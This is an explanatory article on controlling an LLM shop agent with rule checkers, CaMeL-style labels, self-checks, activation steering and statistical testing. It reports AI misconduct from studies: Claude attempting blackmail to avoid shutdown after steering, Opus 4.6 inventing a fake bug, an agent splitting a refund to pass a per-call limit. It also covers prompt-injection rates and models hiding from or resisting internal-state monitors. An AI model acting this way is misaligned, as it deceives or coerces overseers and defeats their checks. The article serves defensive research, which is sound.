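Developers can easily overlook tool calls that bypass the checker. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its checker as a proxy, a program that sits between an existing agent and its outside tools. The proxy requires no change to the agent, but it can't block tools built into the agent, because calls to those never reach it. To cover them, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's own code. The shop could guard against overlooked calls by giving the password for its payment service only to the checker. Any call to `pay_refund`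 that bypassed the checker would then fail.

The information available to the checker also limits the rules it can apply. It can compare $140 with $100, but the tool call doesn't show whether the kettle was cracked. If a manager approves a refund by telephone but doesn't record the approval, the checker will block the refund.

Even a simple condition can be wrong. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) suggests that a developer could detect code that deletes files by looking for a command such as `os.system("rm")`. This condition would miss some deletions because Python has other ways to delete a file.

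### "Never" and "eventually"

Rule (b) forbids an event, the unapproved payment. Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a safety property. As *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines it, every run that violates a safety property has a beginning that nothing later can repair. If P is the set of acceptable runs, this means:

σ ∉ P → there is a finite beginning τ of σ such that τρ ∉ P for every continuation ρ

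For rule (b), τ ends with the unapproved payment, so a checker that acts just before that step can keep the run acceptable by refusing the payment.

Suppose the owner adds a rule that every customer who asks for a refund must eventually get a decision. This is a liveness property. A checker can never tell that the agent has broken the rule, because the decision may still come however long the customer has waited. Refusing an action wouldn't help either, because the agent would break this rule by failing to act.

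A deadline makes the requirement enforceable. If the customer must have a decision within 24 hours, a program with a clock can detect when the agent is about to miss the deadline. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds monitors for both forbidden events and overdue responses. Each rule has its own small automaton, and all the automata read the same record of events. To prevent a late response, the program has to do more than block actions. The edit automata in *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) can insert actions as well as suppress them. For example, when an app stops without releasing its media player, the automaton adds the missing release. The shop's program could similarly pass an unanswered request to staff in the twenty-third hour, though it couldn't supply the decision itself.

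If the agent first writes its whole plan as a program, another program can check the plan for missing steps before the agent acts. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) translate such plans into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. One of their rules requires an agent that opens a security ticket to later resolve or escalate it. Their system rejected all seven unsafe versions of a plan that they wrote, while a checker that looked only at the inputs to each call caught one. They deliberately chose rules that such a checker can't express, so the result mainly illustrates the difference between the two methods. Even if a plan contains the right step, that step may fail when the agent runs it.

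### Two rule languages

An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if all of them are true. This example from Wang and colleagues stops a personal assistant from sending money to the wrong Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task.

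Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Rules for a household robot prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but lowered the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. Rules for a self-driving system prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. For an agent that writes code, the paper reports that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, but its detailed counts show that they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The higher figure probably leaves out two categories in which the agent hadn't produced the fault it was asked for. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so a builder who has to guess the risks will probably get worse results.

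AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule catches it, whereas Progent blocks an action unless a rule allows it. If someone added a `send_voucher` tool, AgentSpec would let it run unchecked and Progent would block it until someone wrote a rule for it.

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls to a tool according to the call's arguments. In most of the tests, a language model wrote the rules for each request and proposed changes as the agent learned more. To control these changes, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true) compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

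A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change adds permissions and needs approval. Only 6% of the changes did.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks that measures how often prompt injection makes an agent do something its user never asked for. Progent reduced the rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though the test approved every added permission automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate was zero. The checker applies its rules exactly, so the remaining 1.0% must come from rules that allowed too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise notes that Progent's guarantee depends on handwritten rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

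Companies already use comparable languages to control what people and ordinary software may do. Shi and colleagues mention Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, and the policy languages of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. They consider these poorly suited to agents, whose legitimate needs change during a task. That objection barely applies to rule (b), since the shop's $100 limit stays the same whatever the customer wants.

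### A $140 refund and two of $70

In Progent's notation, slightly shortened, the shop could write rule (b) like this:

```
forbid refund when { 100 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
allow  refund when { amount <= 100 }
```

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for $140. The model proposes `refund(order=5172, amount=140)`. The checker selects the rules about `refund` and tries the "forbid" rule first. The rule's condition, `100 < amount`, is true for 140, so the checker carries out the fallback instead of the call. The payment service receives nothing, and a person decides. The customer's claims and the model's reasoning don't affect the result, because the rule tests only the amount.

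Progent and AgentSpec both refer doubtful actions to the agent's user. This makes sense for a personal assistant that spends its owner's money, but the user of the shop's agent is the customer. Unless the shop sends these requests to a manager instead, customers will be asked to approve their own refunds.

Progent's default fallback has a different problem because it returns a message that the call isn't allowed and that the model should try other tools or arguments to finish the task. A helpful model might respond by proposing two refunds of $70. Both would pass, because each rule applies to a single call. Progent could stop the second by lowering the limit to $30 after the first, but in its automatic mode a language model would have to propose that change.

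A rule with memory is more dependable. AgentSpec allows one, since its conditions are ordinary functions that can examine what the agent has done so far:

```
rule @refund_total
trigger refund
check total_over_100
      !approved
enforce invoke_action(ask_manager)
        stop
end
```

The two conditions make the same checks as line 14 of the program: the running total for the order and a manager's unused approval.

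| Proposed call | Rule about one call | Rule with memory |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | 140 > 100, ask | 0 + 140 > 100, ask |
| First $70 | 70 ≤ 100, pay | 0 + 70 ≤ 100, pay |
| Second $70 | 70 ≤ 100, pay | 70 + 70 > 100, ask |

The program must take the total from the shop's records, because the agent's own history covers only one conversation and a customer can start another. If a customer requests a $70 refund in two chats at the same moment, the program may read a total of zero for both requests before it records either payment. It should therefore lock the order until it has checked the total, paid the refund and recorded it.

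### Labelling each value with its origin

Rule (c) is harder to check in this way, because a message alone doesn't show whose order its contents came from. The agent may also change what it does if the model mistakes a note in an order record for an instruction.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses both problems. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program, without ever reading the untrusted text that the plan will handle. An interpreter runs the plan and stores the results of tool calls in variables. If the plan needs an address from an email, for example, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads the email and returns the address. Untrusted text can therefore change a variable's value but can't add a step to the plan.

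A changed value can still do harm, for example if it specifies the account that receives a payment. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. One policy for a banking assistant allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source, such as the user's own request.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the shop can't trust its customers that far. The shop's developers should write the plan themselves, as in the twenty-line program, and treat the customer's message as data. If a customer claims that the manager has approved a refund, that claim carries the label "customer", and a policy can require approvals to come from the records.

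For rule (c), each order's details carry the label of the customer who placed it. When a program combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If a reply to Ana draws on both her order and Ben's, the intersection is empty and the checker blocks it. This rule is stricter than necessary. Suppose the depot sends one list of fifty parcels and the quarantined model extracts Ana's line. The line inherits the restrictions of the whole list, so Ana can't learn where her own parcel is. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep, and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the others. The method kept the labels that mattered in almost all attack cases, but this is weaker than the original guarantee. The shop could avoid the problem here by having ordinary code split the list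 before any model reads it.

Some strictness is unavoidable. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* notes that monitors can't generally enforce properties that require looking at several runs, such as noninterference, the strong version of rule (c). Labels avoid this problem by blocking anything that might carry forbidden information, including much that doesn't. Even so, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow.

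Estimates of how much this protection reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an agent without it. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up. Results from Nikolaou and colleagues' runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 imply that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97, so the model and configuration seem to affect task completion a great deal.

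Several successors to CaMeL try to reduce its drawbacks. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, but restricts which calls it can make. With policies switched on, it completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the fixed plan to agents that operate a computer's desktop. Its plans must anticipate what might appear on the screen, so they average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo.

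Protecting each agent also doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Text that the first agent handles as data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions, so the group may be open to attack even when CaMeL protects every member. The paper proposes sending instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised database query keeps commands apart from data. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Separating the channels lowered task completion, but only modestly for the strongest models.

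### Asking the model to check itself

Having the model check its own compliance takes far fewer resources. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that rules work better inside an agent's reasoning than as an outside filter. They compare this to the way people use executive function to stop themselves before breaking a rule. Their prompt instructs the model to pause before any consequential action, name the action, review the relevant rules, reason about whether the action complies, and then proceed, correct itself or refer the case to a person.

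They tested this on agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies, running each of four scenarios ten times with different wording. The model decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. In one scenario, an agent tried to place a $45,000 order, although orders above $10,000 required human approval. In one of that scenario's ten runs, the model made the wrong decision even though it had been given the right rules and had identified the conflict.

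Forty runs are enough to show that the method often works on these scenarios, but too few to show how rarely it fails. If the runs were independent, 38 correct decisions out of 40 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 99%, and nine out of ten on the large order with one from about 56% to nearly 100%. The paper also reports perfect "escalation precision", because the model was right to refer all 19 of the cases that it sent to a person. It should have referred 20, and precision doesn't count the one it missed.

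The experiment didn't include an outside checker, so it can't show that self-checking is more reliable. For the $10,000 limit it almost certainly isn't, since a single comparison in code would be right every time. Bandara and colleagues say that a model can apply a rule's purpose to cases the rule's writer didn't foresee. But in their example, an agent was about to contact an unverified supplier, which the written rule already covered and a look-up in the supplier register would have caught.

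Their argument is stronger for requirements that code can't check. The model could reread its reply and judge whether "it should be with you by the weekend" is a promise that the records don't support. This may catch some breaches of rule (d), although whatever misled the model the first time may mislead it again. For applications that need certainty, Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic checker. In the shop, the self-check could refer extra cases to a manager, but it should not be able to overrule a block.

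### What the checks cost

Checkers also stop legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and CaMeL and their own system each blocked 17. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes another enforcement layer, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use on the same benchmark. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have to follow instructions in external documentation, which a strict rule about where instructions come from would forbid.

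Asking a person for approval can allow such tasks to finish, but each request takes time, and a manager who gets fifty a day may stop reading them. Agents can ask less often if they track where their data came from. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that did this asked for human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than agents that didn't, while completing the same share of tasks.

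Somebody also has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for 750 risky coding instructions, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the robot's hazards. Having a language model write the rules saves labour but can make them too narrow or too broad. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87.26% of risky programs, but some protected only the files named in its examples. For the robot, it turned a guideline about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering plants. An owner who tests each new rule on a few permitted actions as well as forbidden ones would probably catch this mistake.

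Other harms don't appear in any single action. Progent doesn't examine what the agent writes to people, and it can't detect when something has influenced the agent to favour one seller's product among several permitted ones. In the shop, an agent might refund $90 to customers who complain angrily and $20 to polite ones with the same broken kettle. Every payment would pass the checker, and only comparing many conversations would reveal the pattern.

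## Acting on the model's internal states

A checker can block a refund, which is a tool call with an amount in it, more easily than an unsupported promise, which the agent writes in free text. But the model computes the internal states that lead to the promise before writing it, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read and change those states. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists such interventions, along with better inputs and edits to the weights, as ways to control a model. A shop that rents a closed model would need the vendor to read or change the states.

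### Adding a direction

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an internal state, a list of numbers (a vector) that the layer reads and adds to. The state after the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Activation steering adds one more vector along the way. To find a vector for Python as opposed to C++, a researcher runs the model on prompts that ask for each language, averages the states at one layer for each group, and subtracts:

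v = (mean state for the Python prompts) − (mean state for the C++ prompts)

While the model generates text, ordinary code replaces the state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards C++. For example, if states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). An α of 0.5 would then turn the state (1, 1) into (2, 0.5).

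The addition is as dependable as any other line of code, and nothing a customer types can cancel it. Its effect on the text is less certain, because the later layers still process the changed state and the model still outputs probabilities. Like a prompt, steering makes some outputs more likely without ruling any out.

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used five pairs of alternatives, such as Python and C++ or the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. For most pairs, they had 100 prompts that asked for one alternative, 100 that asked for the other, and 100 neutral ones. They used half the prompts to choose the layer and the other half for the final test, in which another model judged which language or library each program used.

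Without steering, the models nearly always answered neutral prompts with familiar tools such as Python and the numerical library NumPy. Adding a vector moved the programs towards the chosen alternative in all three models, almost completely in CodeGemma and less evenly in Llama 3.1. The researchers then added vectors that contradicted the prompt, such as a Python vector when the user had asked for C++. These vectors often competed with or overrode the request, mainly when they pointed to a common tool. It was harder to make the models use rarer tools such as CuPy.

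This is attractive for a shop worried about persuasive customers, but a vector that can override a customer's trick can also override a legitimate instruction. If a model has learned to reassure customers, steering it towards "the records don't give a date" could also be hard, as it was with rare tools like CuPy. The judge in this study checked only which tool the program used, so a steered program could count as a success even if it didn't work.

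### Steering compared with prompting

Comparing steering with a neutral prompt is a weak test, since a developer who wants C++ can usually just ask for it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the more useful comparison, between steering and a prompt that asks for the same thing. Using lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they tried to make two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include each concept while answering unrelated instructions. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The steering methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. The researchers tried up to 14 steering strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

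A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the question scores zero. The table shows each model's average over two layers.

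| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the internal states) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did best overall and gained the most from the larger model. The difference in means, which worked well on programming languages, scored less than a quarter as much as prompting on Gemma-2-9B. Steering a model to choose between two libraries is probably easier than getting it to work an arbitrary concept into an answer without spoiling the answer. The two studies also address different questions, since Wu and colleagues never tested a vector against a prompt that demanded the opposite.

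The steering methods did much better at detecting a concept in a text. Detection scores measure the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it. The difference in means scored 0.942, compared with 0.929 for asking a language model to rate the passage. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal states, scored 0.940 at detection, but its direction scored only 0.098 out of 2 at steering. So a direction that reliably detects a concept may be almost useless for steering.

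Sparse autoencoders, last in the table, are networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Other software then labels each direction with a concept. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels explained part of the autoencoders' weak result, and later work supports this. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) selected and labelled the directions with a supervised method and came close to LoRA's reference score on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original test. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns detection and steering together and narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

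With all these methods, the output gets worse as the steering strength rises. In AxBench, a larger α always made answers follow the instruction less well, and in earlier layers too large an α even made the concept less present. Rahman and colleagues varied α from 1 to 4.5 on one pair of plotting libraries and found that strong steering produced repetitive or unfinished code. A shop would therefore have to tune α on complete replies, since a reply that contains no promises may still be unreadable.

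### How far an instruction reaches inside

A prompt also changes a model's internal states. To test whether words alone can control those states, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 open models to copy a sentence exactly while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as bread. The written output was the same in each condition, so any difference had to be internal.

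They first computed a direction for each concept, by taking the model's state after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the state at each copied token pointed in that direction. Most of their measures express a change in units of the ordinary variation between sentences:

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

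The table shows the six measures for the highest-scoring model and one of the lowest-scoring. Five of the measures use units of this kind, and the sixth, dial rank, is a correlation.

| Measure | What it tests | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | "Think about bread" strengthens the concept | 13.96 | 0.83 |
| Suppress | "Do not think about bread" pushes it below its normal level | 0.43 | 0.15 |
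| Dial rank | Requested intensities from 1 to 4 come out in the right order | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Temporal control | The concept appears in the requested part of the sentence | 4.82 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | The effect holds even on the type of word where it is weakest | 3.42 | −0.11 |
| Layer targeting | The concept appears at the requested layer | 0.027 | −0.002 |

An overall score combines the six measures so that a weak result on one pulls it down. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, and neither model size nor general ability predicted them. Within most model families, newer models scored lower. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer. The score is partly relative, because three of its scales depend on the best result among these 25 models.

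As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, none of these models had special training for the task. They followed two Olmo models through training, and the score rose from about 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4. They also had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. The concept remained detectable as accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, although the effect was uncertain at the hardest level. Thinking about the concept didn't measurably reduce accuracy.

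Kowalski and colleagues also warn that models can hide from monitors that read internal states. Linear probes detected nearly every "think about" trial in most models but missed the vast majority of "do not think about" trials. But suppression mostly returned the concept to the level it has when nobody mentions it, and a monitor is correct not to detect a concept the model isn't thinking about. A stronger test would require the model to *use* the concept while hiding it.

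In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from experiments in which people learn to regulate their own brain activity. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its internal states and had to raise or lower that score. The study used 42 kinds of score, most of them designed to have no obvious connection with the text. On each scale, 100 points covered nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences.

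When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. When another, equally capable model wrote the sentences instead, the scores moved by about as much. The models had at least partly learned which sentences scored well, which requires no access to their own states.

The next experiment removed this explanation by making each of ten models repeat a fixed sentence for 30 turns. The researchers also ran control sessions with random scores, and compared the two instructions:

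effect = (real − control when told to raise) − (real − control when told to lower)

If real feedback raised a score by 3 points over the control under both instructions, the effect would be zero. Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest effect, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B came next with 1.1, then Gemma-4-31B with 0.4, and the other seven models were all within 0.2 of zero. In a similar test with six safety monitors for concepts such as deception, only Qwen3.5-27B had an effect in the requested direction, which was about one point and came from raising the score. No model learned to lower the monitors' scores as instructed, and letting the models reason first didn't produce a lasting effect.

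The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because Kowalski and colleagues named a familiar concept, while Baldelli and colleagues mostly asked for movement along directions that have no name. Prompting seems to work much better for internal states that correspond to words than for arbitrary ones. For the arbitrary ones, even describing how the score was computed rarely helped.

Models may also counteract changes that others make to their internal states. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues in which models noticed steering and recovered from it, and Kowalski and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to detect steering. If recovery becomes common, a steering strength that works for the first few sentences of a reply might not work for the rest.

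### The global workspace findings

The most detailed evidence about internal states that correspond to words comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that a small shared store makes a few items available to all of them, so that people can report those items and reason with them. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude models, and they take no position on whether it involves subjective experience.

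Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state h at one position t changes the final state at the same and later positions t′, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

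Multiplying J by the table that turns final states into token scores gives one direction per token, such as one for "spider". The averaging is meant to separate a direction's general effect from its effect in a single text. The J-space is the set of states formed by combining a few of these directions, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's states.

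The researchers added these directions, removed them and swapped them. To swap "spider" for "ant", they read off two numbers, c, for how strongly each direction is present in h. They then exchange the numbers to get c′ and write the difference back:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two directions, and everything in h unrelated to them stays the same. The table gives some of the results, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless another model is named.

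| Intervention | What changed |
|---|---|
| Swap "spider" for "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer went from 8 to 6 |
| Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The matching new answer came first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
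| Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | A request for an author in that language gave Hugo instead of García Márquez, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish |
| Remove the ten strongest directions at every position | Two-step reasoning fell to near zero at the heaviest setting, while sentiment classification barely changed |

These directions also seem to matter more than their size suggests. The researchers estimated the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split that estimate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the J-space.

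This is the closest thing in these studies to cognitive control inside a model. The question determines what enters the J-space, and what enters it affects the reasoning. Instructions to ignore a concept only partly suppressed it. The models represented it less than when told to think about it, but more than when the prompt didn't mention it. Instructions that said "don't think about" the concept suppressed it less than those that said "ignore" it. A system prompt that forbids delivery promises may therefore keep the idea of a promise active, although the agent won't necessarily make one.

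In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, it attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Anybody planning to steer a product should consider this result, because the words' ordinary meanings wouldn't lead them to expect that removing these directions would change how the model treated a person.

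Outside commentary has focused on what the workspace comparison implies. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts the company invited to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that they wrote their commentary during several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response to their queries. This exchange probably improved the study, but it was not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

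Gurnee and colleagues list several differences between language models and the brain. The theory involves separate specialised processors and signals that loop back, but a language model has no clear equivalent of either within a single pass through its layers. They also say the lens captures the workspace only partly, since it covers only concepts that fit in one token.

A more serious doubt for control is whether the lens works as well on other models. Kowalski and colleagues fitted it to 13 open models. In nine, the lens showed the concept in 76–99% of trials in which the model was supposed to think about it. The lens did worse on the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B.

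### Whether a direction can serve as an interface

Engineers could rely on `promise = 0` as they rely on a variable in a program only if the direction called "promise" meant the same thing in every chat, changing it did not affect other behaviour, and the next model had an equivalent direction.

The evidence on stable meaning is mixed. The model used the direction for "France" to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents, so the direction is more than a label for one kind of sentence. But swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and the "Spanish" direction affected some uses of the passage but not others. One reason to expect this variation is that J is an average. In a particular chat, the effect of a small push v is J(chat)·v, which can differ considerably from J·v. Readings can also drift. In the neurofeedback sessions, Baldelli and colleagues saw monitor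 scores for the same sentence move by tens of points as the conversation grew, even when the feedback was random, so an alarm threshold that suits the first message of a chat may be wrong by the twentieth.

Interference is harder to avoid. If w is the direction for another concept, steering along v changes its reading as well:

(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w)

The last term vanishes only if v and w are perpendicular. A state with d numbers can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model's vocabulary has more than d tokens, so some J-lens directions must overlap. A difference in means also includes everything that differs between the two groups of prompts. If the shop's examples of promises are also friendlier than its other examples, steering against promises will make the agent colder. The blackmail result shows that side effects can be much stranger than this. AxBench and the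 code study each tested one concept at a time, so they don't show whether vectors for two rules would work together.

A vector from one model has no automatic counterpart in another, because the other model may use states of a different length and will have learned its own arrangement. Rahman and colleagues fitted new vectors for each of their three models. They could reuse their method, but it gave near-complete control in one model and partial control in another. The J-lens is easier to transfer in one respect, because a name such as "spider" can identify a direction in any model with that token, but someone still has to recompute the direction and measure its effect.

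Further training can also change what a state contains. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished assistant with its base model on a prompt in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. At the phrase "all my pain is gone", the assistant's top J-lens words included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain" and "now". An alarm triggered by the word "dangerous" would therefore have gone off for the assistant but not for the base model.

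An internal control could still be useful, but a shop that changes its model would have to fit the vector again, choose a new α and repeat its tests. It would also have to retest its prompts, but it could reuse their text.

### Steering against unsupported promises

Suppose the shop runs an open model and tries steering for rule (d). It writes pairs of replies that differ only in whether they promise delivery, computes the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, and subtracts some of that difference from the activations during every chat.

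The vector would represent *promising*, but whether a promise breaks the rule also depends on the order's record. If 200 of 1,000 replies contained a promise and the record supported 160 of them, steering that halved the rate of both supported and unsupported promises would prevent 20 breaches but also remove 80 correct answers that customers wanted. The shop could include the order record in its example pairs and look for a direction that represents "unsupported". None of these studies tested a direction for this kind of relation between a promise and a record, and it would probably be less stable than one for a country or a programming language.

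Reading the states seems more promising than changing them. A detector could flag any reply that appears to contain a promise, and ordinary code could then compare the date with the record or pass the reply to staff. This would catch "in time for the party", which a search for dates misses. But another model could check the finished message for promises instead, and in AxBench, using a model to check text worked almost as well as the internal methods.

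The internal states would be most useful when the model represents a statement as false but writes it anyway. Gurnee and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the J-lens before any word about deception appeared in the text. An agent that makes up a delivery date to calm an angry customer might leave a similar trace, and the shop could hold the reply for a person to check. If the agent has misread the 14th as the 12th, there may be no such trace, but comparing the date with the record would still reveal the mistake.

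## Verifying the whole system, and again when the model changes

Suppose the shop now runs its agent as the twenty-line program, with a grammar for the reply record and a checker in front of the payment service. The owner wants to know how often the whole system will do something wrong. A programmer can work out how some of the parts behave on every possible input, but the shop can only estimate how often the model's answers fail by running the model and counting the failures.

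| Part | Evidence available | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and mask | Proof that every completed record is well formed | A correct parser and a schema that matches what the shop meant |
| Payment checker | Proof that no refund above $100 goes out without approval | No other route to the money, and accurate records |
| Code between the model calls | Proof in principle, review and tests in practice | The definition of the programming language |
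| The model's judgements | An estimated failure rate | Realistic test inputs and a reliable way to recognise failures |

A proof covers every input, including ones nobody has thought of, so the proven parts add nothing to the failure rate while their assumptions hold. They also limit the damage from the model's mistakes, since the payment checker enforces its limit even when the model misreads the amount. The shop can therefore focus its tests on three remaining mistakes: refunding the wrong order, refunding the wrong amount, and promising a delivery that the records don't support. False statements to customers can be expensive. Stoica and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave out the wrong refund policy, which the airline then had to honour.

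### How many clean runs are enough

In the invented test of the prompt-only agent, two of 100 requests ended in an unapproved refund, but the true rate could be well above 2%. A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives an upper bound. With k failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

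C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For two failures in 100 runs, p is 6.2%. So an agent that its owner expects to make six unapproved refunds in 300 requests could be making 18.

With no failures, only one term of the sum remains:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and more if any run fails.

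| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that also bounds the failure rate from below. If n runs produce no failures, the upper bound is about 3.7/n, so 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim that the rate is at most 0.12%, instead of 0.1%.

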